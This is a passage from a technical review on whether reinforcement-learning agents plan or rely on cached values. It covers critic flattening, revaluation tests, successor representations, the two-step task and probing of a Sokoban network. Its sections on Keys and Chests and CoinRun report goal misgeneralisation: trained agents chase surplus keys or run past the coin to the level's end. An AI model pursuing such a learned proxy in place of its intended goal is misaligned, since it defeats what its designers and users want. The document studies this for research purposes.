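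The training targets help explain the flattening. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return is the same from every point in a response. A correct response of 1,000 tokens therefore gives the critic 1,000 targets of 1, even for tokens before a lucky recovery from a mistake. The critic can reduce its error by recognising the response as a whole, without learning which steps changed the chance of success. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* proposes training the critic on fewer positions in each response.

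A flattened value estimate can hide foresight as well as give a false appearance of it. If a model sets up a useful intermediate result and its chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7, a flat critic will show no rise. The estimate can also move in the wrong direction. *TPPO* (2026) compares changes in the critic's estimate with changes in the success rate of sampled continuations between fixed points in a response. Suppose the critic's estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while the real chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7. If the response is correct, the final reward of 1 exceeds the critic's estimate by 0.4 at the first point and 0.5 at the second. It would exceed the real chance by 0.6 and 0.3. Training with the critic's estimates would therefore give more credit to what the model did after the second point, when it should give more to what the model did after the first.

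The language model may have the information even when a critic fails, since the probes that Choi and colleagues trained were often more accurate than a critic. Before treating a flat curve as evidence against planning, a researcher would need to try such a probe and sample continuations from the steps in question.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tries to improve the critic by having it write out its reasoning before it gives a value. This critic ranks possible actions more reliably than one that outputs a number immediately, and it generalises better to unfamiliar problems. A high value from it need not be cached, because the critic may work through the consequences of a step when it makes the estimate. However, the model that chose the step may not have done any such reasoning.

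## When the critic values a proxy or disagrees with the agent's actions

A critic that is accurate throughout training can still mislead a researcher about the agent's goal. It may assign a high value to an item even when it is useless, because the item was always useful in training. Separately, the agent's actions may not follow the critic's values at all.

### Keys with no chest to open

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) studied an agent in Keys and Chests, a maze game adapted from the Procgen game Heist. The agent picks up any key it walks over. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent is rewarded for opening chests but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

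In the test mazes, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen. The detours reduced its return because rewards were discounted.

Koch and colleagues write that the agent values collecting keys more highly than opening chests, but they infer this from its behaviour and don't report the critic's estimates for this game. They count an agent as having a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not the network represents the goal.

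The same behaviour could arise in several ways. The critic may have overvalued keys and passed the error on to the actor during training, or the actor may head for any key it sees, whatever the critic's estimate. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post describing the same experiments, suggested that the agent might be following a fixed order, going to all the keys first and then all the chests.

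### A value test for surplus keys

A value test would show whether the critic overvalues keys. The researcher takes a state with three unopened chests and no keys left in the maze, then changes only the number of keys the agent holds. If there are c chests, the agent holds k keys and it can open the i-th chest on action s_i, the correct value is

$$V(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{\min(k,\,c)} \gamma^{\,s_i - 1}$$

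Suppose the agent can open the three chests on its 10th, 20th and 30th actions, and γ is 0.999, as in the experiments. The table compares the correct values with those of an invented critic that adds 0.98 for every key:

| Keys held | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Critic that counts keys | 0 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 2.94 | 3.92 | 4.90 |

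The two agree closely until every chest has a key. After that, another key is worth nothing, but the invented critic still adds 0.98.

Training could easily produce a critic like this. Suppose a training maze starts with m keys and 2m chests. Once the agent has opened j chests, it holds at most m − j keys and 2m − j chests remain, so there are always at least m more chests than keys in its inventory. A critic could then estimate the return fairly well by counting unused keys and ignoring the chests. The test would therefore show how the critic generalises to a situation that never came up in training.

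The correct values should come from rollouts, because they depend on what this agent does with its keys. If it chases the keys displayed in its inventory, an extra key may lower its return, in which case an accurate critic would give that key a negative value. The test state should also have no keys left in the maze. Otherwise, moving a key from the maze to the inventory would save the agent a detour, so an accurate critic would value the move even if the key opens nothing.

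Adding a fourth chest, which the agent could open on its 40th action, would also help. The fourth key should then be worth about 0.96. If the critic gives the fourth key no value with either three or four chests, it may just not respond to inventories larger than those in its training.

### Training with some surplus keys

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built their own version of Keys and Chests to study how often an agent must see surplus keys in training. They varied the share of training mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests from zero to 10%, and the rest had 3 keys and 10 chests. They trained each agent for 400 million steps and tested it on mazes with surplus keys.

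With ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes, agents did poorly on the test until the share reached about 10%. The researchers also recorded the average number of keys the agents carried, since an agent carrying more than three keys in a maze with three chests is probably collecting too many. This average followed the same pattern as the returns. Neither measure is conclusive alone, because collecting a surplus key on the shortest route to a chest takes no extra steps.

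Rare mazes have little effect on training because mistakes in them barely lower the average return. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, failing completely in one maze in a thousand lowers an agent's average return by at most 0.001. Similarly, learning that surplus keys are worthless would do little to reduce the critic's average loss.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that favour mazes with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. One of these methods also makes altered copies of such mazes. When that method used the exact best return, which the researchers computed by comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests, the agent coped well with surplus keys at every nonzero share they tested.

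The exact best return is usually unavailable, so they also ran the method with the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze. This version did worse than ordinary training. If the agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in a maze, its highest return there is at most 1, and the estimated regret may be close to zero. The method then skips that maze, even though the agent could earn nearly three times as much there.

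These results also concern behaviour, but the environment would suit the value test. The inventory has its own input channel with one cell per key, so a researcher could add a key without changing the rest of the observation. It would also be useful to compare the agents trained on different shares of surplus-key mazes. If the value of a fourth key fell to zero only in agents that had stopped collecting too many keys, overvaluing keys would more plausibly explain the detours.

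### The CoinRun agent walks past the highest value

In normal CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right, next to the end wall. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on these levels and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

jbkjr and Langosco asked whether the critic ignored the coin too. They plotted the value estimate over one test episode and found that it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the end wall than at any point that could be a response to the coin. They concluded that the actor and the critic had both come to favour the end of the level.

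In a 2022 revision of the paper, Koch and colleagues tested the actor and the critic separately. The critic's value estimate was high at the end wall, and the coin did not affect the estimate (n = 950). When they made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases, past the state with the critic's highest estimate.

An agent trying to reach the state with the highest value would have stopped at the wall. This agent did not stop in any of the 114 cases, so "keep moving right" describes its behavior better. If the cases were independent, the chance that it would stop is probably below 3%.

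The actor and the critic are small networks on top of a shared body, so they could use the same features, but their tasks differ. The actor chooses a direction, and in normal levels moving right is nearly always correct, so it has little need to detect the end wall. The critic estimates how soon the reward will come, and the wall is a reliable sign that the coin is close. This difference has no visible effect in normal levels.

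A permeable wall is also unfamiliar to both the actor and the critic. The agent never went beyond the end wall in training, so the critic's estimates there may be arbitrary, and the result does not show that the actor and the critic disagree in normal levels. But it does mean that researchers can't find the actor's target by looking for the highest value, at least once the level has changed.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The higher this percentage, the less often the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. Repeating the value tests on these agents would show whether the critic begins to respond to the coin at the same percentage as the actor.

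### Hilton's comments on the attributions

jbkjr and Langosco also applied the tools from the CoinRun attribution study to its published network, which ignored the coin just as their own agent did. In normal levels, the tools attributed some of the value estimate to the coin. When the coin was elsewhere, it generally received no positive attribution. The researchers also looked for features that detect coins, but found the results inconclusive, since several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

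Jacob Hilton, the first author of the attribution study, commented on the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the interpretability experiments:

- The published network had learned on the original version of CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares in the top left of the image. The test images were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the position of the coin.
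- The researchers used the altered levels both to select the most important directions in the network's activations and to attribute value to them. A direction for coins might still contribute to the value estimate, but too weakly to be among those selected. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on normal levels and then computing the attributions on the altered ones.
- If the coin direction does contribute less in the altered levels, the earlier layers may respond less to the coin, or the later layers may give that response less weight. He thought both were probably happening.
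- The images that activate a feature most strongly can nearly all contain coins even if the feature gives coins only a small weight.

As of September 2025, nobody had replied to him under the post. His second point matters most for the critic, because it means the absence of attribution is not good evidence that the coin has no effect. Comparing the critic's outputs directly, as in the 2022 revision, avoids this problem because it doesn't require choosing directions.

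The revision also includes attribution maps that show how much each pixel affects the value estimate. The end wall has a large effect in both normal and altered levels, while the coin does only occasionally. Koch and colleagues found the sign of an effect hard to interpret, so they relied only on its size. They concluded that the wall seems more important, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

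### From a value map to the agent's reasons

A value map shows the critic's estimate for each position the agent could occupy. Before using it to explain the agent's choices, a researcher has to show that it agrees with them. For each available action, the researcher can get the reward r and the next state s′ from the simulator and compute the score r + γV(s′), then check whether the actor prefers the action with the highest score.

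In normal CoinRun levels, the value map and the rule "move right" would recommend the same action almost everywhere, so a high rate of agreement would not be informative. States where the map and a simple rule recommend different actions would make a more useful test. One such state is a fork in Keys and Chests with a chest on one side and a surplus key on the other.

Even at such forks, the critic's values and the agent's choices could agree simply because the actor and the critic learn from the same episodes. The researcher must therefore also change the features that the value estimate depends on and see whether the agent's choices change. Since the critic's output doesn't affect how the agent acts, the edit must be in the layers that the actor and the critic share. The CoinRun attribution study did this when it removed the buzzsaw feature, and Bush and colleagues applied the same kind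 of intervention to plans.

Such edits redirected an agent trained in the original Heist game, where it may need to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. Researchers put the trained agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one of the four items in each arm. It could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key 93% of the time. When they added a constant to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key in up to 94% of trials. When they subtracted a constant, it went for the red key in up to 52% of trials.

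In another test, setting the activations to zero in the regions covering three of the arms made the agent always go to the fourth. It avoided those regions whichever items they contained, so the activations seem to mark places to visit rather than particular items. This is stronger evidence than the test that added constants, because zero is within the activations' normal range, while large constants can push the network into states that never occur in play. Most of the results come from a single checkpoint, so the details may differ in other networks.

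These experiments tracked the agent's choices, but the same edits could test a value map. Suppose the map is highest at the blue key and an edit makes the agent go to the green key instead. If the highest value also moves to the green key, the map and the choice probably depend on some of the same features. If it stays at the blue key, the map does not explain the new choice. Equally large edits in random directions would be a useful control.

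## Tests that separate cached values from planning

A cached value goes out of date when the world changes, whereas a planner can compute a new one as soon as it learns of the change. Revaluation tests use this difference. After training, the researcher changes a reward or a transition late in a chain of events and lets the agent discover the change without revisiting the early states. The researcher then measures the agent's values or choices in those early states before it can learn anything new there. If the agent relies on cached values, they will be the same as before the change.

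### Rats, mazes and spoiled food

The idea for these tests comes from animal psychology. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats wander through a maze for ten days without food. On the eleventh day they put food at the end, and by the next day the rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. The rats had apparently learned the layout before it was of any use to them, which psychologists call latent learning. The experiment is not a clean revaluation test, however, because the rats walked through the whole maze on their way to the food.

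Outcome devaluation separates cached values from planning more cleanly. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain it through a disagreement between Tolman and Edward Thorndike. On Tolman's account, a rat presses a lever because it expects a particular outcome, so it should press less if it no longer wants that outcome or if pressing no longer produces it. On Thorndike's account, past rewards have strengthened the response itself, so the rat should keep pressing. Drummond and Niv credit Tony Dickinson and three other psychologists with pointing out that these predictions conflict.

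*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version of the test in which a rat learns to press two levers for food pellets of different flavours. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and lets the rat press again without delivering any food. A rat that foresees what each lever produces will prefer the lever for the other flavour, while a rat with only a cached value for each lever will treat them alike. The second lever controls for loss of appetite, which would make the rat press both less.

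*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) uses reinforcement learning to model habits as cached values learned by TD, and goal-directed actions as a tree search that chains together predictions about the next step. A cached value is a single number with no record of which food it came from, so spoiling the food does not change the value.

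The same animal can show both patterns. Rats stop pressing a lever for a spoiled food after moderate training, but keep pressing after extensive training. If they have two actions that earn different foods, they remain sensitive to the food's value even after extensive training. Entering the food tray, the last action before the reward, also seems to stay sensitive for longer, although Daw, Niv and Dayan consider that evidence less persuasive.

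They explain these results by supposing that the brain uses whichever system is less uncertain about an action's value. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so it is more reliable early in training, but each further step of search adds noise. Cached values take longer to learn but then require little computation to read out. If this is right, a single devaluation result applies only to one action at one stage of training. Tests of a deep network should therefore be repeated at several checkpoints and distances from the reward.

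### Two keys and two changes

Suppose an agent can fetch either a red key or a blue key. From either key's square, it picks up the key, walks three steps to a keyhole and turns the key. The red key opens a red door for a reward of 1, and the blue key opens a blue door for a reward of 0.5. The reward comes on the fifth action, as it did from the key's square in the corridor. With γ at 0.9, the red key's square is therefore again worth 0.656, and the blue key's square is worth half that, 0.328.

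After training, the researcher either removes the red door's reward or keeps the original rewards and makes the red key open the blue door and the blue key open the red one. In both cases, the agent starts each new episode at the keyhole holding a key, so it never returns to the squares where the keys lie.

An agent with a TD table updates only its value for standing at the keyhole, so the values of the key squares stay at 0.656 and 0.328.

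A planner recomputes both values. It predicts that picking up the red key leads to the keyhole and then to a door, and it uses its current information about that door.

Between these two lies the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Instead of one number per state, the agent stores a prediction of how often it will arrive in each future state, with later arrivals discounted:

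$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{1}(S_{t+k+1}=s') \;\middle|\; S_t=s\right]$$

The indicator **1**(·) is 1 if the agent arrives in s′ at that step and 0 otherwise. (Many papers also count the current state, which shifts the powers of γ by one.) If r(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′, the value is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,s')\, r(s')$$

The agent can learn M with a TD update much like the one for values:

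$$M(S_t,s') \leftarrow M(S_t,s') + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf{1}(S_{t+1}=s') + \gamma M(S_{t+1},s') - M(S_t,s')\,]$$

For the red key's square, M is 0.656 for the state "red door open" and 0 for "blue door open", so the square's value is 0.656 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.656. When the red door's reward disappears, the agent changes r for that one state, and the value of the distant key square falls to 0 at once. When the doors swap, r stays the same but the entries of M become wrong. The update corrects M only for the states the agent visits, so the key squares keep their old predictions.

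| | Red key's square | Blue key's square |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change, all three agents | 0.656 | 0.328 |
| Red reward removed: cached values | 0.656 | 0.328 |
| Red reward removed: successor representation | 0 | 0.328 |
| Red reward removed: planner | 0 | 0.328 |
| Doors swapped: cached values | 0.656 | 0.328 |
| Doors swapped: successor representation | 0.656 | 0.328 |
| Doors swapped: planner | 0.328 | 0.656 |

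Spoiling a rat's food changes the reward, not how actions lead from one state to another. Outcome devaluation therefore can't distinguish tree search from a successor representation, even though psychologists have long used it as the standard test of goal-directed action. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues more generally that TD learning can look partly model-based if its inputs are predictions of future states.

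The successor representation can also fail when only a reward changes, because M depends on the policy. For example, the agent might start on a new square three steps before either key, having learned always to fetch the red one. M from the starting square is then 0.9⁷, or 0.478, for the red door and 0 for the blue door. If the red door now gives no reward, the successor representation assigns the starting square a value of 0, which is correct for the old policy. A planner would switch to the blue key and assign the square a value of 0.239. Psychologists call this kind of test policy revaluation.

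The test result also depends on how the agent defines its states. If it attaches the reward to turning the red key instead of to the red door opening, the swap looks like a change in reward, since turning the red key now yields a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. A successor representation built on those states would pass the test. The researcher can prevent this by ending the new episodes just as the door opens, before any reward, so that the agent sees which door the key opens but not how much reward turning it yields.

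An agent may also pass by planning in the background. If, after learning about the change, it replays stored memories of walking from the key to the keyhole, ordinary TD updates will carry the new value back to the key's square, and the value it later reads out will be a cached one. To rule this out, the researcher has to stop the agent from updating its values between learning of the change and taking the test.

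### How people respond to the two changes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people with changes of both kinds. In the design, as later papers describe it, participants first learned two chains of three states. One ran from state 1 through 3 to 5 and paid $10, and the other ran from 2 through 4 to 6 and paid $1. In the next phase they started from state 3 or 4, so they did not see states 1 and 2 again:

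| Phase | From state 3 | From state 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 5, then $10 | 6, then $1 |
| Reward revaluation | 5, then $1 | 6, then $10 |
| Transition revaluation | 6, then $1 | 5, then $10 |

Finally, participants chose between states 1 and 2. They should have switched to state 2 after either change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally treated success after either change as a sign of model-based learning, but a learner using the successor representation should succeed only after the first.

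The review *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that people responded to changes in both reward and transitions, but did significantly better after a change in reward. Cached values alone can't explain why people responded to both changes, and a successor representation alone can't explain how they adapted to new transitions. The review concludes that people use both a successor representation and a model.

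People might instead be pure planners who learn new rewards faster than new transitions. Policy revaluation tests this because it changes only the rewards, so such a planner should do well. Participants did about as badly as after a change in transitions, and significantly worse than after an ordinary change in reward, which is evidence against that explanation.

The partial success with new transitions is harder to interpret. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) simulates a learner that also tracks its uncertainty about the successor representation. Because its errors for neighbouring states are correlated, evidence about state 3 also changes its predictions for state 1. This learner reproduced people's partial success without replay or search. The failures in the two-key table therefore apply to a successor representation learned by standard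 TD. A small shift in the right direction after a swap is weak evidence of planning.

### The two-step task

Revaluation usually gives one measurement per change, and after a few changes the subject may start to expect them. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that includes a small revaluation in every trial. The participant first chooses action A or B. A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the other 30%, and B does the reverse. In each state the participant chooses between two more actions, each of which pays with a probability that drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

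Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in state b and wins. If the participant uses cached action values, the win makes A more attractive. A planner instead raises its estimate for state b, say from 0.5 to 0.6, and leaves state a at 0.5. It then values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B at 0.57. It therefore tends to switch to B.

| Last trial | Cached action values | Planner |
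|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

These are tendencies, so researchers estimate them from hundreds of trials. Planning appears as an interaction between transition and reward. In the original study, people's choices showed both patterns. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that researchers had associated with model-free learning, showed them in about the same proportions.

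The task gives people little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* finds in simulations that planning does not improve accuracy. Akam and colleagues simulated a model-free agent and a planner, both tuned to maximize reward. The model-free agent was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for choosing at random at both steps. Akam and colleagues therefore tried a simpler version in which common transitions occurred 80% of the time, each state had a single action, and in alternating blocks one state was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials in this version and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

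But in this version the model-free agent also showed the interaction that is supposed to indicate planning, although it ignored transitions. The cause was the agent's values before each trial. When the agent strongly preferred an action, that action was usually correct, and correct choices tend to produce either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. Sorting trials by these outcomes therefore also sorts them by how strongly the agent preferred its choice beforehand. Akam and colleagues removed the false signal by including whether the choice was correct as a term in the statistical analysis.

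The same method could not remove a second problem. The state that gave a reward on the last trial is a good predictor of the best next action, so an agent can use ordinary model-free training to learn fixed responses, such as "after a reward in state b, choose B", without ever predicting where B leads. Analysing earlier trials as well distinguishes this agent from a planner, because those trials affect only the planner's choices.

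A better imitator of planning estimates after each trial which state currently gives more reward, and has a fixed response to each possibility. In the simulations, this agent got about as much reward as the planner and looked very similar in all the standard analyses. Fitting exact models of both agents to the choices told them apart, but that works only if the researcher has thought of the right alternative models.

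Changing the task is more reliable. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the transitions sometimes reverse, so that A usually leads to state b. A fixed response to a reward in state b is right in some periods and wrong in others. An agent could still learn a separate set of responses for each arrangement, so reversals rule out only the simplest imitations of planning.

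### A network that learns with its weights frozen

The same doubts apply to the best-known deep learning result on the two-step task. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes how Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network, which has a memory that it updates at each step, on many related tasks. A model-free algorithm slowly adjusted the network's weights during training. After training, the network could learn a new task of the same type by updating only its memory, with its weights fixed. Its choices on the two-step task showed the planner's pattern.

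*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier account of this work, reports the pattern in a version of the task modified to make planning more worthwhile. It concludes that the learning procedure inside the network can differ greatly from the one that trained it. The result supports that conclusion well, since a network that only repeated rewarded actions would have shown no effect of rare transitions.

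This result is weaker evidence that the network looks ahead. If action A usually leads to state a in every training episode, training can build the link between them into the weights. The network then only needs to track which state is yielding reward, as the second imitator does. An informative follow-up would change the transitions from episode to episode and withhold some arrangements until the test.

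*Been There, Done That* (2018) gives a similar network a store of past episodes and adds a barcode at the second step that links the trial to a particular earlier one. The network learned to choose first actions as a planner would if it had recalled that earlier trial, while also using the two ordinary strategies. It needs more than one running estimate to do this, because the relevant reward may have come many trials earlier. However, a learned response to the retrieved memory could still produce the right first action without planning.

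### Deep agents that go on training

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a revaluation test, modelled on the experiments with animals and people, for agents that keep updating their weights. LoCA stands for local change adaptation. The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2, and at first T1 gives the larger reward. After the agent has learned to head for T1 from everywhere, the reward at T1 drops below the one at T2. The agent then experiences only the area around T1 and gets no signal that the task has changed. The researcher checks whether it now heads for T2 from the rest of the environment.

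Only a reward changes, but the best route changes almost everywhere, so this is a policy revaluation. A successor representation learned while always heading for T1 would correctly lower the value of T1 but would contain little information about how to reach T2. The test doesn't include a change in transitions.

The original score measured how much reward the agent lost once it could move freely again. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) criticises this score for depending heavily on choices such as where the test episodes start. An agent with a good internal representation may also retrain quickly and score well without using a model. The paper argues that the score can show whether a method adapts, but little else about model-based learning. A later, simpler version of the test evaluates the agent while its experience is still limited to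 the area around T1.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) takes the LoCA results to show that an agent can learn a model and search with it, yet still fail to revise the outdated part while keeping the rest. One difficulty is the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which many agents train. Old memories of T1 contradict the new reward, but if the buffer discards old memories in general, the agent loses what it knew about T2. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding old experience only from places near where the agent is gathering new experience. An agent can therefore fail a revaluation test because of how it stores past experience, even if it would plan competently with an up-to-date model.

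### What a memoryless critic can be tested on

If a researcher secretly removes the reward for diamonds in Crafter, the frozen, memoryless critic that Naderi and colleagues study must give the same values as before, because its input and weights are the same. Any memoryless agent would fail this test, even one that runs a full search on a built-in model, so failing it doesn't show whether an agent plans.

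The change must therefore be visible to the agent. In the two-key world, each door could display its reward, and a sign by the keyhole could show which key opens which door. The researcher can then edit the sign and read the critic's value at the red key's square.

If the signs varied during training, however, the critic may have learned to look up which door the key opens, read the number on that door's sign and multiply it by 0.656. That rule gives the correct value after both changes in the two-key table without simulating any steps. If the signs never varied, reading them would not have improved the critic's predictions during training, so a failure shows only that it ignores them.

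Withholding some combinations from training helps to separate a general rule from memory. Four keys and four doors can be matched in 24 ways. Withholding six of these at random would almost always leave every pairing, such as red key with green door, somewhere in training. A stricter test withholds all six arrangements that contain one chosen pairing and evaluates the critic on them. A critic that gives the right values has combined facts about a key and a door that were never paired in training.

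The look-up rule would pass that test too, so the researcher should also test longer chains. A key could open a box that holds another key, which opens another box, and so on until the last key opens a door. The critic trains on chains of up to three links, and the researcher tests it on six. A rule with one look-up per link, fitted to three links, will fail at the fourth. Correct values on longer chains would suggest that the network uses a procedure it can repeat, which is closer to search.

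### Revaluation inside an agent's memory

A researcher can give agents with memory a test much closer to the original one. The weights stay frozen, and the whole test takes place within one episode. The agent first visits both keys and both doors. The researcher then moves it to the keyhole with the red key in hand, lets it discover the change, moves it back to the red key's square and records the first value estimate there. If the observation at that square is the same as before, any difference from the earlier estimate must come from the agent's memory of what happened in between.

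The blue key has the same role as the rat's second lever. If the red door no longer gives a reward, the red key's value should fall to 0 while the blue key's stays at 0.328. If both fall, the agent may have lowered its value estimates in general after missing a reward. The researcher can also reduce the red reward to 0.25 instead of removing it, which should give the red key a value of 0.164. Moving the agent to the keyhole and back without changing anything shows how much the move alone affects the estimate.

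The actor needs a separate test at a fork between the keys, because after a swap the critic might correctly assign the higher value to the blue key while the actor still walks to the red one. The CoinRun agent similarly walked past the point where its critic's value was highest.

Training history matters here as much as it does for a memoryless critic. If keys never changed doors in training, the agent may treat the swap as a fluke, and ignoring flukes may have worked well during training. If the red and blue keys often swapped doors, it may have learned a fixed response to that swap. A reasonable compromise is to let other pairs of keys swap during training and save the red and blue pair for the test.

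Freezing the weights also does not rule out planning in the background. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* mentions an extension of the 2018 network whose internal activity can update its policy from imagined experience. Such an agent might revise its values as soon as it notices the change at the keyhole, and later recall the result.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer to learn in context on planning tasks inspired by rodent experiments. The network stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier events and read them when it had to choose, a strategy that matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. These results are cached, but within the current task and in a form the network can still combine with other information, so neither "cached" nor "planned" alone describes the strategy well.

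Varying the order of events could show which parts such a network computes in advance. In a transformer that processes its history strictly from first to last, later observations can't alter the activations stored for earlier ones. If the memories of both keys come first and the news of the swap comes last, the stored results can't include the swap, so a correct value must depend on computation after the news arrives. If the network succeeds only when the news comes before the memories of the keys, it probably relies on results it stored earlier.

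Experimenters can also tell a language model directly that an outcome is now worthless. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes devaluation experiments on trained AI agents as a way to study disorders of habit in people. The experimenter would either tell the agent about the change or set the reward to zero in a separate phase without comment. Telling the agent puts the conclusion almost directly into the input, so a model could pass by following the hint. The paper also warns that devaluation tasks are simple and so can be solved in many ways.

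A model may fail the two-key test because it cannot retrieve what it knows about the doors. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that AI systems are worse than animals at retaining information that has no immediate use and applying it to a later task. They did better when an oracle with perfect retrieval put the relevant past experience back into their context. If the model passes once the researcher restates the facts about the doors, but not what the keys are now worth, retrieval was the problem. The researcher can also test whether the model works out the answer when it chooses by varying how much computation it can do first, since extra computation should not improve a value that it recalls.

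## Evidence of planning from inside agents, and what value adds to it

Researchers use revaluation tests to infer planning from what an agent values or does after a change. They can also look for the plan itself in the network's activations, and this work provides the strongest evidence that agents trained without a model can plan. Most of it studies one puzzle game, and very little of the evidence comes from the critic.

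### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The usual training levels have four boxes, four targets and an 8 by 8 playable area. The agent can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent typically gets a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 more for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step.

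Guez and colleagues designed the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the type of network that the Sokoban studies examine. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers stored there and on the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The standard version stacks three such layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next. The network is trained with ordinary actor-critic methods, and no part of it is designed to predict the next observation.

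After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large network without memory solved 96%, an agent that simulates the future with a learned model solved 84%, and a network whose structure copies a planning algorithm solved 56%. When the number of boxes rose from the four used in training to seven, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%, while the performance of a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick fell by 18.5%.

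Guez and colleagues then cut the number of training levels from 900,000 to 10,000. The performance gap between training levels and new ones was 6.5% for the standard DRC and 33.5% for the smaller one. If the networks had mainly been memorising levels, we would expect the larger one to have the bigger gap. With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues think a small set contains too few easy levels for the agent to learn from first.

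The DRC's good results on new levels could partly reflect a network design that suits grids. The DRC uses the same weights at every position on the board, so anything it learns about pushing a box in one corner also applies in the others. The effect of extra thinking time is harder to explain this way. Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more ticks but no new information. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, defined as those an earlier agent had failed ten times. A simpler network with memory but no board-shaped layout did not improve with the extra steps.

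### Reading the plan and changing it

If the network uses the extra ticks to plan, its activations should contain a plan that improves over those ticks. Bush and colleagues looked for such a plan with linear probes. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet it predicted far better than a probe given the square itself. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

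*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports similar probes on harder levels, where pushing each box straight to the nearest target fails. The box probe predicted pushes with over 90% accuracy 50 steps before they happened.

Bush and colleagues edited the activations to test whether the agent uses what the probe reads, which accurate prediction alone doesn't show. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent would normally choose the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at the squares of the short route, and its direction for the first move of the long route to those at the square where that route began. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used randomly initialised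 probes of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls for the agent's route had a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points in every layer, so some random edits must have worked quite often. The evidence for box routes is clearest in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked.

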